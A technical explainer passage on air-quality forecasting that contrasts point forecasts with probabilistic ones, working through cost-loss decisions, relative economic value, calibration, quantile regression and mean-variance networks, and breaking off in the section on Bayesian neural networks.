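# Probabilistic forecasts and point estimates in air-quality prediction

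## Air-quality forecasts, the decisions they serve and the uncertainty they carry

An air-quality forecast estimates how much of a pollutant the air over a place will contain at a later time, usually a few hours to a few days ahead. Public agencies issue these forecasts daily, and schools, city governments and people with asthma plan around them. Most forecasts give one number, or one colour on a scale, for each place and day. The number is nearly always wrong by some amount, and forecasts usually don't indicate how large the error might be.

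### Pollutants and indices

Forecasters mostly follow PM2.5, PM10, nitrogen dioxide and ozone. PM2.5, or fine particulate matter, consists of particles with a diameter of 2.5 micrometres or less. PM10 includes all particles up to 10 micrometres, so it covers PM2.5 as well as coarser material such as road dust. Some particles, such as soot, smoke, desert dust and sea salt, enter the air directly. Others form there from gases, as sulphate does from the sulphur dioxide that power stations release. Nitrogen dioxide comes mainly from burning fuel, and in cities mainly from traffic. Ozone forms in the air when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours, rather than being emitted directly.

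Long-term exposure to PM2.5 contributed to an estimated 4.9 million deaths in 2023, according to *State of suspense* (Snell, 2026), an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Exposure lasting only hours or days kills roughly a million people a year, according to *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale* (Kheder, Boy and Liu, 2026), which presents Foehn, a neural network that forecasts PM2.5 on a 1 km grid. Forecasts can reduce these short-term deaths most directly, because a warning gives people time to stay indoors.

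The World Health Organization's guidelines, WHO (2021), recommend a daily mean of no more than 15 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), to be exceeded on no more than three or four days a year. DieselNet's *WHO releases new Global Air Quality Guidelines* lists a daily level of 45 µg/m³ for PM10 and an eight-hour level of 100 µg/m³ for ozone.

Few members of the public think in micrograms, so governments convert concentrations into an air-quality index with named bands. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses six. Their current limits for PM2.5 come from EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024):

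| Category | Index | Daily mean PM2.5 (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.0–9.0 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 |
| Very Unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 |
| Hazardous | 301+ | 225.5+ |

The index rises linearly within each band, so 90 µg/m³, about halfway through "Unhealthy", has an index of 175. The band limits come from a 2024 soot rule that industry groups and several states challenged. A federal appeals court refused to revoke the rule in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

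Official health advice changes abruptly when PM2.5 reaches 55.5 µg/m³, but the estimated health risk does not. WHO's guidelines put the rise in deaths at about 0.65% for each extra 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5 on a given day, assuming risk rises linearly. Advice on ozone also changes at a threshold. At an index of 150, VCAPCD's *Air Quality Index*, the guidance of a Californian air district, advises children, older adults and people with lung disease to reduce heavy outdoor exertion. At 151, it advises them to avoid it and everyone else to reduce it.

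### What hangs on a forecast

Most uses of an air-quality forecast are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an agency should send an alert or a school should move sports day off the field. The European Parliament's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe. Recast* summarises a directive that requires EU countries at concrete risk of passing an alert threshold to have short-term action plans with emergency measures, such as limits on vehicles.

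Officials in Delhi sometimes impose restrictions because of a forecast, before measured pollution reaches the usual threshold. The city has a plan with four stages of restrictions, each tied to a range of the Indian air-quality index. On 2 November 2026, with the index at 324 and forecast to stay at a similar level, officials ordered Stage II, which includes daily sweeping and watering of roads, as IANS's *Delhi-NCR pollution* (2026) reported. Four days later they moved to Stage III. That stage normally starts at 401 and the index stood at 382, but the official forecast put the city in the "severe" range from 7 to 9 November, according to Mufti (2026), in *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR*. Stage III bans non-essential construction, takes older petrol and diesel cars off the road and moves classes online for pupils up to Class 5, as IANS's *GRAP III imposed in Delhi-NCR amid rising pollution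 levels* (2026) set out. Acting on the forecast risks disrupting builders and parents unnecessarily, while waiting for the reading means the measures start only after the air has become severe. The forecast, as Mufti described it, gave a category for each day but no probabilities.

The municipality of Trondheim, Norway, wants to know when particles will exceed a limit, partly because cleaning dust off the streets is expensive. Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting* that it may be best to start cleaning only when the forecast is above the limit and confidence in it is high. A single-number forecast is not enough to apply this rule because it doesn't include a measure of confidence.

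### Two families of model

A chemistry-transport model is a physics-based simulation of how pollutants enter the air, travel, react and leave it. ECMWF runs one, IFS-COMPO, for the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), the EU's air-quality and atmosphere service. In the cycle Snell's article describes, the system first estimates the present state of the air by correcting its previous forecast with satellite readings. It then simulates how winds carry particles, gases react, and rain or contact with the ground removes some of the pollutants. CAMS publishes the forecasts twice a day, for up to five days ahead, on a grid with cells about 40 km wide.

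Machine-learning models leave out most or all of that physics and fit statistical relations to past data. Some learn from monitoring stations, as in Murad and colleagues' 24-hour forecasts of particle levels at four stations in Trondheim, which use earlier readings, weather, traffic counts and street-cleaning reports. Others learn from simulations. *AIFS-COMPO* (Harder, Flemming and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network trained mostly on two decades of ECMWF's reconstructions of past weather and pollution, which blend simulation with observations. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere three hours ahead from the two latest states, then uses its own output to forecast further. Against independent measurements, it matched or beat IFS-COMPO on several key pollutants. A five-day forecast took 50 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 1,000 seconds on 8,000 conventional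 processors for IFS-COMPO. In hybrid models, a neural network replaces only the slow chemistry part of a simulation.

Air-quality models can be trained on station readings, which are real measurements but exist only where there are monitors, or on simulated or reconstructed fields, which cover everywhere but have errors that the model can learn. Foehn was trained on estimates from satellites and weather records, fitted to station measurements. At India's monitors, these estimates run 5.9 µg/m³ too low, and Foehn's forecasts run 10.9 µg/m³ too low.

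Most models in both families issue a single value per place and time. Kheder and colleagues describe the operational global forecasts as single fields "with no probability on which a warning can act". Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their review *Deep learning for air pollutant forecasting*, say the same of standard deep learning. They attribute the problem in simulations to computing demands. Weather services routinely run 30 to 50 slightly different forecasts to see how far they diverge, but repeating a full chemistry simulation that often takes too much computing for daily use. At the speed Harder and colleagues report, however, fifty runs would take about forty minutes on one processor, though the runs might not differ from each other by as much as they differ from actual pollution levels.

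### Terms

A point forecast, which much of the literature calls deterministic, gives one value without indicating how far off it may be. A probabilistic forecast gives a range with a stated probability, a set of possible outcomes or a full distribution. *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols for weather: from the present state X(t), a point model produces one future state X(t+Δt), while a probabilistic model produces the distribution P(X(t+Δt) | X(t)), which describes how likely each future state is given the present one.

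Δt is the lead time, or how far ahead the forecast looks. At a lead time of one day, Foehn's error against its 1 km reference data is a third lower than the error from using the usual value for the time of year. At one week, it is 3% lower.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, and forecasters read the spread among its members as uncertainty. The simplest estimate of an exceedance probability, the forecast probability that pollution will pass a given limit, is the share of members that exceed it. Kheder and colleagues ran 16 members for a haze episode over northern China in January 2022 and mapped the probability of passing 75 µg/m³. If 12 of the 16 members exceed that limit at some location, the probability there is 75%. Small ensembles give coarse probabilities because few values are possible. The four members used in the year-long global test allow only 0, 25, 50, 75 and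 100%.

The usual score for point forecasts is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For forecasts ŷ and measurements y over T occasions,

RMSE = √( (1/T) · Σ (ŷₜ − yₜ)² )

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each miss, so large misses count for more. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 14 µg/m³ average 5, but their RMSE is 7.2. At monitoring stations around the world in 2022, the one-day-ahead RMSE for PM2.5 was 15.2 µg/m³ for the CAMS forecast and 12.7 for Foehn. The US band "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups" is only 20 µg/m³ wide, so even a forecast in the middle of it is 10 µg/m³ from either edge, less than a typical miss. The global figures are raised by very polluted places (Foehn's RMSE at Japanese stations was 5.9), and a single RMSE cannot separate easy days from hard ones. Tao and colleagues point out that two forecasts of the same value can deserve very different confidence depending on the weather.

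### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Air-quality researchers often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals, and the difference is large enough to change a decision. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the model's average prediction, while a prediction interval is meant to contain the future measurement itself with a stated probability.

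Suppose a model's records hold 100 past days much like tomorrow. PM2.5 on those days averaged 40 µg/m³, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 12. The standard error of the average is 12/√100 = 1.2, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 38 to 42. Single days vary more than the average of 100 days, so the 90% prediction interval for tomorrow is wider, from about 20 to 60 if the values follow a bell curve.

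A reader who takes 38 to 42 for the range of tomorrow's air will conclude that the "Unhealthy" limit of 55.5 is out of reach. On the same numbers, the chance of passing it is about one in ten. Collecting more data makes the confusion worse. With 10,000 similar days the confidence interval shrinks to 40 ± 0.2, while the prediction interval barely moves. (Real pollution values have a long upper tail, so a bell curve is a convenience here.)

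*AQFusionNet* (2025), which describes a model that forecasts from images and sensor readings, contains an example of this mix-up. Its section on prediction uncertainty divides the standard deviation of the model's errors by the square root of the number of test samples, which gives about 5 µg/m³ for PM2.5. This is the standard error of the average error, and it does not measure how far off tomorrow's forecast may be. Four times as many test samples would halve it without improving any forecast.

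### Where the uncertainty comes from

Weather is the most familiar source of uncertainty in air-quality forecasts. Small errors in the estimated starting state of the atmosphere grow with time, and a wind shift that comes a few hours later than forecast can leave a city's own smoke over it for an extra morning.

Emissions are harder to predict because they depend on what people do. Tao and colleagues give the example of a new factory, which may run for months or years before it appears in the databases that models rely on. Fires are harder still to predict. Foehn uses the fires burning on the day it issues a forecast, so no member of its ensemble includes a fire that starts two days later. Emissions then react to form other pollutants at rates that depend on sunlight, temperature and what else is in the air, and doubling one ingredient may not double the product.

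Air-quality observations are sparse and indirect, and the sensors add noise. Satellites measure how much all the particles in a column of air together dim sunlight, and ECMWF's system has to assume how that total divides among dust, smoke, sulphate and other particles. Clouds and orbits leave gaps in 60–70% of scenes, according to a figure cited by Tao and colleagues, and thick smoke can block the view on the days that matter most. On the ground, 141 of 234 countries had no regular PM2.5 monitoring in 2019, and the average person lived 220 km from the nearest monitor.

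The remaining source of uncertainty is the model. Its grid may be too coarse. Kheder and colleagues estimate that on an average day in 2022, 186 million people breathed air above 37.5 µg/m³, one of WHO's interim targets, although the mean for their 40 km grid cell was below it. Even a perfect forecast of the cell means would have missed them. The model's equations or network may also have the wrong form, and it may have been fitted to too few severe episodes to predict one well.

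Murad and colleagues divide much of this uncertainty into two kinds, a distinction that recurs throughout the field. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, the scatter that remains for a given set of inputs however much data the model has. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself. It is greatest where the training data include few similar cases, and more data reduces it. In the example of the 100 days, the 12 is aleatoric and the 1.2 epistemic, and the prediction interval uses the two combined, √(12² + 1.2²) ≈ 12.06. With only four similar days on record, the epistemic part would be 6, and the estimate of 12 would itself be very unreliable.

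The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. In a model without traffic counts, the difference between a busy and a quiet rush hour is noise, and adding the counts makes part of it predictable. A model of the wrong form doesn't fit comfortably into either category, and Murad and colleagues list it as a separate source of uncertainty.

The distinction matters in practice because some common methods capture only the noise. Murad and colleagues trained a standard decision-tree model on one year of data to predict the probability that particle levels would exceed a limit, and they note that its probabilities leave out epistemic uncertainty. Such a model can give a probability of 5% on a day of smoke unlike anything in its training year, and that 5% looks the same as one based on hundreds of similar days.

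## What a decision-maker needs from a forecast, in theory

A point forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to one value, which can be chosen in several ways. Suppose smoke is lying over a city. There is an 80% chance that the wind picks up overnight and brings PM2.5 down to 20 µg/m³, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and PM2.5 reaches 100. The mean, weighted by probability, is 36. The median is 20. The 90% quantile, the lowest level that PM2.5 has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding, is 100. On the US index, 20 is "Moderate", 36 is "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups" and 100 is "Unhealthy", so three forecasters who agree about the weather could publish three different categories.

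### How the error measure picks the number

Which of these numbers a machine-learning model gives depends on its loss, the error measure that training minimises. The mean has the lowest average squared error, and the median has the lowest average absolute error. In the smoke example, the average squared error is 1,024 for the mean, 36, and 1,280 for the median, 20. The average absolute error is 25.6 for the mean and 16 for the median. To get the 90% quantile, a modeller can weight each µg/m³ of under-forecasting nine times as heavily as each µg/m³ of over-forecasting.

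Forecasters often don't know which summary of the possible outcomes, such as the mean or median, their users want, and users often don't know which one they are getting. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates the possible consequences with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and about a twentieth of the statistician's percentage error. A third forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew in advance that forecasts would be judged by absolute error, forecast the median and had an absolute error of 0.86, lower than the pessimist's.

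Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters the error measure beforehand or to ask them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a particular quantile. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) similarly asks users to disclose how they will judge a forecast, and adds that the measure should reflect how much an error would harm them. A parent who reads "36" in a bulletin has no such agreement with the forecaster, and can't tell whether 36 is the average of a forecast that includes a one-in-five chance of 100.

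### Why squared error flattens peaks

Squared error is the usual way to score forecasts in weather research. Gneiting found 109 papers in the 2008 volumes of four meteorology journals that scored forecasts, and 98 of them used it. Training on squared error also makes a model less likely to forecast sharp peaks that it cannot place exactly, which matters for pollution.

Suppose a narrow smoke plume will add 80 µg/m³ to one of two neighbouring grid cells, with an even chance of each. A forecast that puts the plume in one cell is exactly right half the time and misses by 80 in both cells the other half, so its total squared error is either 0 or 12,800 and averages 6,400. Leaving the plume out also gives 6,400. Forecasting an extra 40 in both cells gives 3,200, the lowest possible average, even though neither cell will ever have an extra 40. If the health limit is 55 µg/m³ and the air is otherwise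 clean, the forecast with the lowest average error stays below the limit in both cells, although one of them will exceed it.

Meteorologists use the term "double penalty" when a misplaced storm or plume counts as an error both where it occurred and where the forecast put it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, shows that for the same small displacement, the penalty is about four times as large for a feature half as wide, so training smooths out narrow features first.

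Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short proof of the general effect. They scale the measurements to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the forecasts have a standard deviation s and a correlation ρ with the measurements, then

expected squared error = s² + 1 − 2sρ

This is smallest when s = ρ, so with a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has a standard deviation only 60% as large as that of the measurements. If daily PM2.5 at a station averages 25 µg/m³ with a standard deviation of 15, and measurements and forecasts are both normally distributed, measured values exceed 55 µg/m³ on about eight days a year. The best-scoring forecasts have a standard deviation of 9 and exceed 55 µg/m³ about once in six years.

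Kheder and colleagues describe the same smoothing in neural networks that forecast air pollution, but it isn't inevitable in a point forecast. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast, a weather model that gives a single forecast, with a loss that no longer rewards damping features the model can't place. The retrained model realistically represented details as small as 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before, and better predicted cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. A sharper point forecast still has to put the plume in one cell or the other, though, and in the two-cell example it would be wrong half the time with no indication of uncertainty.

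### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have used a simple model of yes-or-no decisions since the early twentieth century, according to Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from ECMWF. A user can pay a cost C to protect against a harmful event. Without protection, the user suffers a loss L if the event happens and pays nothing if it doesn't. Let p be the probability of the event. Protecting costs C in every case, while not protecting costs p × L on average. Protecting is the cheaper choice on average when C is less than p × L, which gives the rule:

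protect when p ≥ C/L

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. For an air-quality warning, p is an exceedance probability. For example, *CAFE-AQI* (Islam, Jany and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the chance of an index of 151 or more in Bangladeshi cities.

L should include only the harm that protection avoids. Suppose smoke on a school's sports day would do €20,000 of harm, and moving the event indoors would cost €2,000 and prevent half of that harm. The other half would happen indoors or outdoors, so it doesn't affect the choice. The ratio is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and the school should move the event if the chance of smoke is at least 20%.

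Real cost-loss ratios seem to be mostly low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for raisin growers who dry their fruit outdoors, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for carrying extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. People with ratios this low should act even when the probability of the event is small.

The model assumes that users can put a price on every outcome and care only about their average expense over many occasions. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) concede in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* that some losses, such as deaths, can't be expressed in money. Richardson instead derives the threshold probability from users' preferences, by asking how they would choose between a guaranteed moderate outcome and a gamble on the best or the worst one. Someone who dreads the worst outcome gets a lower threshold than C/L and so protects more often.

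### Two days with the same point forecast

Suppose the limit is 35 µg/m³ and a model forecasts a mean of 30 µg/m³ for two days, one with settled weather and one with unsettled weather. The forecast errors follow a normal distribution on both days, with a standard deviation of 3 µg/m³ on the settled day and 12 µg/m³ on the unsettled one. The limit is then 1.67 standard deviations above the forecast on the settled day, which gives about a 5% chance of exceeding it, and 0.42 standard deviations above on the unsettled day, which gives about a 34% chance.

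With its ratio of 0.2, the school should do nothing on the settled day and move its event indoors on the unsettled one. Its expected expense is about €480 from the small risk on the settled day plus €2,000 for the move, or €2,480 in total. A school that compares the point forecast with the limit sees 30 on both days, so it never acts and has an expected expense of about €3,860. Moving both events would cost €4,000. Because the point forecasts for the two days are identical, the school cannot use them to choose the cheapest option.

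### Relative economic value

Relative economic value compares what a user saves by following a forecast with what the same user would save with a perfect one. Without a forecast, a user who knows only how often the event happens can either always protect or never protect, and will pick the cheaper policy. If the event happens on a share o of days, the average daily expense is

E(no forecast) = the smaller of C and o × L

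With a perfect forecast, the user protects only when the event is coming:

E(perfect) = o × C

With a real forecast, the user pays C for every warning and L for every event without one. If hits, false alarms and misses make up shares h, f and m of all days,

E(forecast) = (h + f) × C + m × L

The relative economic value is then

V = (E(no forecast) − E(forecast)) / (E(no forecast) − E(perfect))

V is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than always or never protecting. If V is negative, users would do better to ignore the forecast.

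Suppose PM2.5 passes the limit on 10 days in every 100, and a warning service catches 7 of them and raises 5 false alarms. The value of these warnings differs a lot between users:

| Cost-loss ratio | Best policy without a forecast | Value of the warnings (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | always protect | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | protect or not, at equal expense | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | never protect | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | never protect | −0.05 |

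The user with a ratio of 0.02 might be an asthmatic for whom an evening indoors is a minor inconvenience. This person does worse by trusting the warnings than by staying in every evening, because the three unwarned episodes do far more harm than the extra evenings indoors. For the user with a ratio of 0.6, protection is so burdensome that the five false alarms cancel the benefit of the seven hits.

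Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson evaluated ECMWF's single forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day during the winter of 2001–02. Users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none, and most of the real ratios Richardson lists are below 0.2. ECMWF's ensemble was worth more to every user, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

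V is usually a potential value, which assumes that people follow the rule exactly, as in Kheder and colleagues' estimate for PM2.5. The baseline also matters. Pollution often stays high for days, so persistence (assuming that today's conditions continue) is a stricter test than always or never protecting. *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (2026) compared a forecast with persistence for issuing alerts on days with high gas concentrations. It found no credible evidence that acting on the forecast was worth more when both methods issued the same number of alerts. The forecast was worth more only when it issued about 1.5 times as many alerts as persistence.

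### How far a point forecast can go

Some decisions need no probabilities. *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* (2024) tested whether single-valued forecasts help people in the United States choose the best hour to go outside. On days when PM2.5 passed 35 µg/m³ in at least one hour, three of the forecasts nearly halved the extra exposure from not choosing the best hour, compared with persistence, described in the study as a weak baseline. A person who has already decided to go for a run needs only to know which hour will probably be cleanest, so a point forecast that ranks the hours correctly is enough.

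For a yes-or-no warning, a single number can also be enough for one user. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that a user with a cost-loss ratio α needs only the quantile at probability 1 − α. Protecting when this quantile reaches the limit is the same as protecting when the exceedance probability reaches α. The school with a ratio of 0.2 needs the 80% quantile, which is 32.5 µg/m³ on the settled day and 40.1 on the unsettled one. Only the unsettled day passes 35, so the school makes the right choice on both days. A model still has to estimate how uncertain each day is to produce this quantile, so the school is using a probabilistic forecast reduced to one number.

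A user with only a point forecast can lower the warning level. If forecast errors always had a standard deviation of about 8 µg/m³, the school should act whenever the forecast reached 28, and a probability would add nothing for this school. But the uncertainty in air-quality forecasts varies from day to day, and so does the right warning level. The school should act once the forecast reaches 32.5 if the standard deviation is 3, or 24.9 if it is 12. A fixed level of 28 leads to needless action on settled days and missed episodes on unsettled ones.

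Lowering the warning level still recovers much of the value. If settled and unsettled days are equally common and the forecasts are spread evenly over this range, lowering the level from 35 to 28 removes about 60% of the school's avoidable expense. The best fixed level, about 30, removes roughly 70%. The school can save the rest only if it knows whether the day is settled or unsettled.

In weather forecasting, a single forecast can also serve some users better than an ensemble at short lead times. Zhu and colleagues compared a 14-member ensemble with one forecast on a finer grid, which took about as much computing, for air pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere in spring 1999. One day ahead, the ensemble was worth more to most users, but those with cost-loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 did better with the single forecast. Five days ahead, the ensemble was better for virtually everyone.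 Zhu and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to its ability to identify unusually uncertain days. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) report that adding a distribution of past errors to a single forecast improves its value, but that the ensemble is still better several days ahead. Most air-quality warnings look only a day or two ahead, where the ensemble's advantage is smaller.

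A fixed warning level also can't serve people with different costs. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two farmers in an area where frost comes on 20% of nights. The first has a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 and should protect the crop when the chance of frost is 5% or more. The second has a ratio of 0.9 and should wait until frost is almost certain. A yes-or-no forecast that is right about 80% of the time is useless to both, so the first will protect every night and the second never will. An air-quality agency that issues one alert for a whole city has the same problem, because any level it picks implies a single cost-loss ratio for everyone, including asthmatic children and building contractors.

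### When the probability is wrong

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. A badly calibrated probability can be worse than no forecast. A person who can spend €500 to avoid losing €10,000 worth of health in bad air has a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. Without a forecast, this person should take the precaution every day if bad air comes on 10% of days. If a model wrongly treats the unsettled day as a settled one and gives a probability of 4.8% when the true figure is 34%, the person skips the precaution, and the expected expense for that day rises from €500 to about €3,400.

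Past forecasts can correct this kind of error. Zhu and colleagues explain that if an event has happened 40% of the time when half of an ensemble's members forecast it, the forecaster should issue 40% instead of 50%. They fitted the correction to forecasts from February 1999 and tested it on forecasts from April to June. Some earlier studies had chosen the best warning thresholds using the same data on which they then measured value, which overstates the forecast's value. The correction needs enough past cases, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it is harder for rare events. For air quality, these include the smoke episodes that matter most.

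Small ensembles cause a related problem. With 14 members, the lowest probability above zero is about 7%, so the ensemble couldn't guide people with lower ratios, and its value for users with very low ratios was slightly negative. Richardson found in an idealised study that for events with a frequency of 1%, ensembles of several hundred members could bring further benefits, mostly to users with low ratios.

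### Do better scores bring better decisions?

Developers usually compare probabilistic forecasts using general scores such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole distribution and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig examined whether models that score better also lead to better decisions. Their study covers weather but not air quality.

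Raeth and Ludwig compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model that also generates ensembles. Each gave 50 forecasts for every day of 2021 at lead times of up to 15 days. They then simulated people in Europe who had to decide whether to protect crops from frost, whether to launch measures against heat, or how much wind power to promise to the grid. They wrote a cost function for each task, which sets the cost of every action in every kind of weather, and varied its thresholds and penalties to represent different users. Each simulated user chose the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast. The researchers measured the actual costs and the cost gap, which is the difference between expected and actual cost. A large gap means that users are misjudging their risk when they plan.

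In the frost task, the two models had similar CRPS results for temperature at 15 days, but their simulated costs differed. The machine-learning model's costs were up to 15% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, and up to 11% higher for sensitive crops. In the heat task, where standard scores again differed little, the machine-learning model's costs were up to 9% lower at 10 days when the threshold temperature was high. The models differed more in the gap between expected and actual cost, by up to 19% for frost and 18% for heat.

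The wind-power task showed only small differences. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because wind operators make decisions across the whole range of wind speeds, so a general score measures roughly what they need. A farmer worried about −4 °C needs accurate probabilities around −4 °C, and a score averaged over all temperatures gives those temperatures little weight.

Palmer and Richardson explain that the standard skill score based on CRPS can be read as the average economic value of a forecast over all event thresholds and all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. So, in theory, two models can have the same score and still differ in value to a particular user. The average gives equal weight to every cost-loss ratio, but the ratios in Richardson's examples are all 0.125 or lower. Air-quality agencies care mostly about a few limits in the upper part of the concentration range, so they are closer to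 the frost and heat cases than to the wind-power one.

The size of the effect in air quality is less certain. The largest differences appeared 10 to 15 days ahead, much further than most air-quality warnings extend. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, so some of the differences may come from the records. Both models were probabilistic, so the study doesn't measure how much either improves on a point forecast. The researchers invented plausible costs because they could not find a published cost function for any weather decision. They suspect that many real cost functions are commercially or politically sensitive.

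## How prediction intervals are produced

The school in the previous section could choose correctly once it had the 80% quantile of tomorrow's PM2.5, or the chance that PM2.5 would exceed its limit. A model can learn to output such a quantity directly. Forecasters can also run many versions of a model and estimate uncertainty from how much their predictions differ, or measure a finished model's past errors. These methods capture different sources of error, so two intervals labeled "90%" for the same day can differ greatly in width.

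### Quantile regression

Quantile regression changes only the loss that a model minimises in training. Let q be the forecast, y the measurement and τ the probability that defines the quantile, such as 0.95 for the 95% quantile. The pinball loss is

loss = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.95, each µg/m³ of under-forecasting adds 19 times as much to the loss as each µg/m³ of over-forecasting. The average loss is lowest at the quantile, which can be shown by raising the forecast q by a tiny amount d. This lowers the loss by τ × d when the measurement lies above q and raises it by (1 − τ) × d when the measurement lies below. If F is the probability that the measurement lies below q, the two effects cancel on average when (1 − τ) × F = τ × (1 − F), which simplifies to F = τ. In the earlier example of a city with an 80% chance of 20 µg/m³ and a 20% chance of 100,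 the average loss for τ = 0.9 is 14.4 for a forecast of 20, 12.8 for the mean of 36 and 6.4 for 100.

To produce a 90% interval, a modeller trains a model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte (2021), in *Comparing quantile regression methods for probabilistic forecasting of NO2 pollution levels*, built a full distribution for nitrogen dioxide at one of Madrid's more polluted stations, for each of the next 60 hours. They used the pinball loss to train linear regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, with five copies of each, one per percentile. Because the logarithm of the concentration at the station roughly follows a bell curve, they then fitted a bell curve to its five predicted percentiles. The fitted curve gives the chance of exceeding any limit. If the median for an hour is 80 µg/m³ and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, the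 chance of exceeding 180 µg/m³, which counts as harmful in Madrid, is about 2%. Few measurements are that high, so this probability depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

Some models can produce quantiles without the pinball loss. An ordinary random forest sorts past cases into groups and averages the measurements in each group, while a quantile forest keeps all the measurements and calculates quantiles from them. A nearest-neighbour model finds the past hours most like the coming one and fits a normal distribution to the measurements that followed. In the Madrid comparison, nearest neighbours took about 7 seconds to train, boosted trees 43 seconds, and a forest that estimates the parameters of a distribution 290 seconds, all of which are practical for one station.

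Quantile regression captures only aleatoric uncertainty, so its intervals don't widen for a day unlike any in the training data. If a separate copy of the model is trained for each quantile, the quantiles can also cross, so that the 95% forecast for some hour is lower than the 90% forecast. Extreme quantiles are estimated from few cases. A year of hourly readings has only about 88 hours above its 99% quantile, and most of them may come from two or three episodes.

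The quantile loss also does not guarantee coverage on new data. It sets the right share of the training measurements below each quantile, and a flexible model can do that by memorising them. The 90% intervals that Murad and colleagues trained this way for Trondheim contained far fewer than 90% of later measurements. Training with a quantile loss is therefore weak evidence of good intervals. *FuXi-Air* (Geng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a 72-hour model of six pollutants in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, partly to quantify uncertainty, but the five evaluation measures it lists all apply to point forecasts.

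### Networks that output a mean and a variance

A neural network can also output two numbers for each hour, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve. Squared error can't train σ, because σ doesn't appear in it. Murad and colleagues instead minimised the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted curve gives a high probability to the value that occurred:

loss = ½ × [ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / σ² ]

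The first term of the loss grows with σ, which penalizes wide curves. The second term penalizes a miss more heavily when σ is small. For a forecast that misses by 10 µg/m³, the loss is 4.5 with σ = 5, 3.7 with σ = 10 and 4.0 with σ = 20. The loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's misses in similar conditions, so the network learns to give larger values of σ for unsettled days. A 90% interval is then μ ± 1.645σ.

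Predicting a standard deviation as well as a mean takes almost no more computation than a point forecast. Like quantile regression, this kind of network captures only the noise in the data, and its intervals also depend on the bell curve being the right shape. For a clean site with a mean of 10 µg/m³ and a standard deviation of 8, the 90% interval runs from −3 to 23, and the chance of exceeding 35 is 0.09%. A curve with the same mean and standard deviation that is symmetric on a log scale gives an interval from 2.5 to 25 and a 1.6% chance of exceeding 35. The upper ends of the two intervals are close, but the chances of exceeding 35 differ by a factor of about 18.

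### Many networks instead of one

A single network gives no measure of whether its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are right. Murad and colleagues tried several ways of estimating this uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, all of which produce many networks that fit the training data about equally well. The networks' predictions should be similar where the data determine the answer, but can differ where there are few past cases.

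In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. The modeller chooses a starting distribution p(w), the prior, and training looks for a distribution q(w) that minimises

loss = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E[log p(D | w)]

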